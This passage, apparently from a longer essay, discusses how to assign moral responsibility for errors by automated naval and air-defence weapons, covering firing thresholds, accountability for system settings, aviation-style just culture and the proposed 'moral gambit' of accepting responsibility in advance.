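The firing threshold is harder to enforce than the mode. No console displays the probability that a contact is hostile, so a captain with a recorded threshold of 80 percent could always claim he had met it. Criteria that can be checked against a log would work better, such as the contact's speed and height, the minimum range for a radio call, and the equipment that must be working before the contact's silence counts as evidence. Coco mentions a related proposal to require operators to explain in full why they approved a machine's choice of target or did not veto it. With less than a minute to act, a crew could write such an explanation only afterward, when it would have a strong reason to make its thinking look careful.

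A record can also protect its writer more than it informs the crew. In a BBC documentary that Montgomery quotes, David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, complained that ships in the Gulf received worst-case intelligence warnings every day. If anything happened, he said, the senders could "go back to the file and pull out a warning". A commander could likewise shift blame to the watch by writing thresholds so strict that any shot or delay would violate one of them. To prevent this, the commander's superiors would have to approve the thresholds beforehand and share responsibility for them.

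### Placing responsibility with those who choose the settings

A broader proposal extends shared responsibility to the people who choose a system's settings, holding them responsible for the errors those settings make likely. In the Tornado case, this would shift attention from the two soldiers in the van to the people who wrote and accepted the very broad criteria for identifying a missile. The soldiers would be excused for acting on a label they had no good reason to doubt, but they would still be at fault if they had ignored clear evidence on their screens that the aircraft was friendly.

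A captain's "absolute" responsibility does not have to be exclusive, so the Navy can hold him answerable for his ship and also hold an admiral answerable for the mode he ordered. Captains also choose many settings themselves, so the proposal would often leave the responsibility where it was. These are two replies to the obvious objection that the proposal weakens a captain's authority and gives him an excuse for everything.

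The right person is harder to find higher up. An engineer designs the software, testers report its faults, a procurement officer accepts it, and a general decides how to use it. Each can say that someone else had the final decision. If a service responds by naming one official to sign for the settings, that person may become the new moral crumple zone, unless they also have the power and money to change the settings. A useful test is whether the official could have refused to field the system without losing their job.

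### Just culture

"Just culture" comes from aviation safety. Under European Union rules on reporting aviation incidents, frontline staff should not be punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training. Gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. The main purpose is to encourage reporting, since people who expect punishment for every mistake tend to hide their mistakes, and the organization then cannot correct the causes.

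The psychologist James Reason popularized a substitution test for separating the two groups. An investigator asks whether someone with the same training, in the same position, might well have made the same error. The Vincennes identification supervisor who left his IFF display set to the wrong range would probably pass. Moncrief is a harder case because many officers might also have expected the Iraqi jet to fly past, but the Coontz's crew had taken precautions against a similar one. Even if he sincerely believed the ship was safe, the Hanit's electronics officer would probably fail because he didn't tell his captain that he had switched off a major defense.

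Just culture could have helped most before the Gettysburg fired. If sailors could report IFF failures and missed messages without fear of punishment, the next watch would be more likely to learn of them. But there is no public evidence that such fear kept the Gettysburg's sailors from reporting problems.

Supporters of strict command accountability worry that leniency would lower standards. Under just culture, a service can still remove a captain who made an honest error if he is no longer fit to command, without treating him as an offender, though the difference may seem small to an officer whose career ends either way.

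A more serious difficulty, which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker has stressed, is who decides what counts as an honest error. If the Navy decides, it may call a sailor reckless when his error embarrasses the service and honest when punishing him would expose a superior. The substitution test can also be too lenient. If every ship in a fleet neglects its warning receivers, each operator behaves as his colleagues would, so all of them would be excused under the test. An investigator would then have to look at the commanders who let the practice spread.

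### Accepting responsibility in advance

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard consider cases where an autonomous weapon does something nobody intended or predicted, so it seems unfair to blame anyone. In 2022 they proposed that the people who design, develop or deploy such a weapon should knowingly accept moral responsibility beforehand for its unpredictable effects, which they call a "moral gambit". Their conditions for making this fair include that those people understand the system, that its use is necessary and worth the risk, and that there are independent audits and remedies for mistakes.

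The proposal covers only non-lethal weapons, so it does not directly apply to Phalanx or Patriot. A gun that shoots at missiles is an unclear case, because its intended targets carry nobody but its mistakes can kill. If a navy extended the idea to automatic mode, the captain who ordered that mode would accept responsibility for unpredictable results, including a hit on a friendly jet. He could not then excuse himself by showing that he had been careful or that he could not have predicted the hit. The sailor at the console would have an excuse unless he had ignored a chance to stop the shot.

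Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, replies that armed forces would probably not enforce a signed acceptance of responsibility, so it would have little practical effect. His main example is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. He also cites Amnesty International, which found in 2014 that the US military justice system relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders decide whether a case went to trial. His objection fits the case of the Vincennes better than that of the Stark.

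Chomanski expects that commanders would become too cautious if the military did enforce the arrangement. He compares them with officials at the Food and Drug Administration, who can expect much more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered insulin, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski also quotes two legal scholars who wrote, 20 years after the Srebrenica massacre, that peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

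The comparison works less well for a ship defending itself. Patients who die waiting for a drug are hard to identify, but a missile strike on a frigate is obvious. A captain who fears blame for using automatic mode must also fear being hit, as the Stark was, if he leaves the gun in standby. Chomanski's warning applies better to those who defend other people, such as an officer who decides not to station a battery near a town, because later deaths may be much harder to connect to that decision.

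A navy could reduce the bias by requiring the captain to sign for standby as well as for automatic mode, much as Hegseth's memorandum requires a signature for refusals. He would then accept responsibility for either choice, which would make him compare the risks. But his acceptance could hardly be called voluntary if his orders had already sent him into crowded airspace with a gun that could not reliably tell a jet from a missile. Taddeo and Blanchard's argument depends on people accepting responsibility willingly, so the superior who ordered the deployment would have to sign too.
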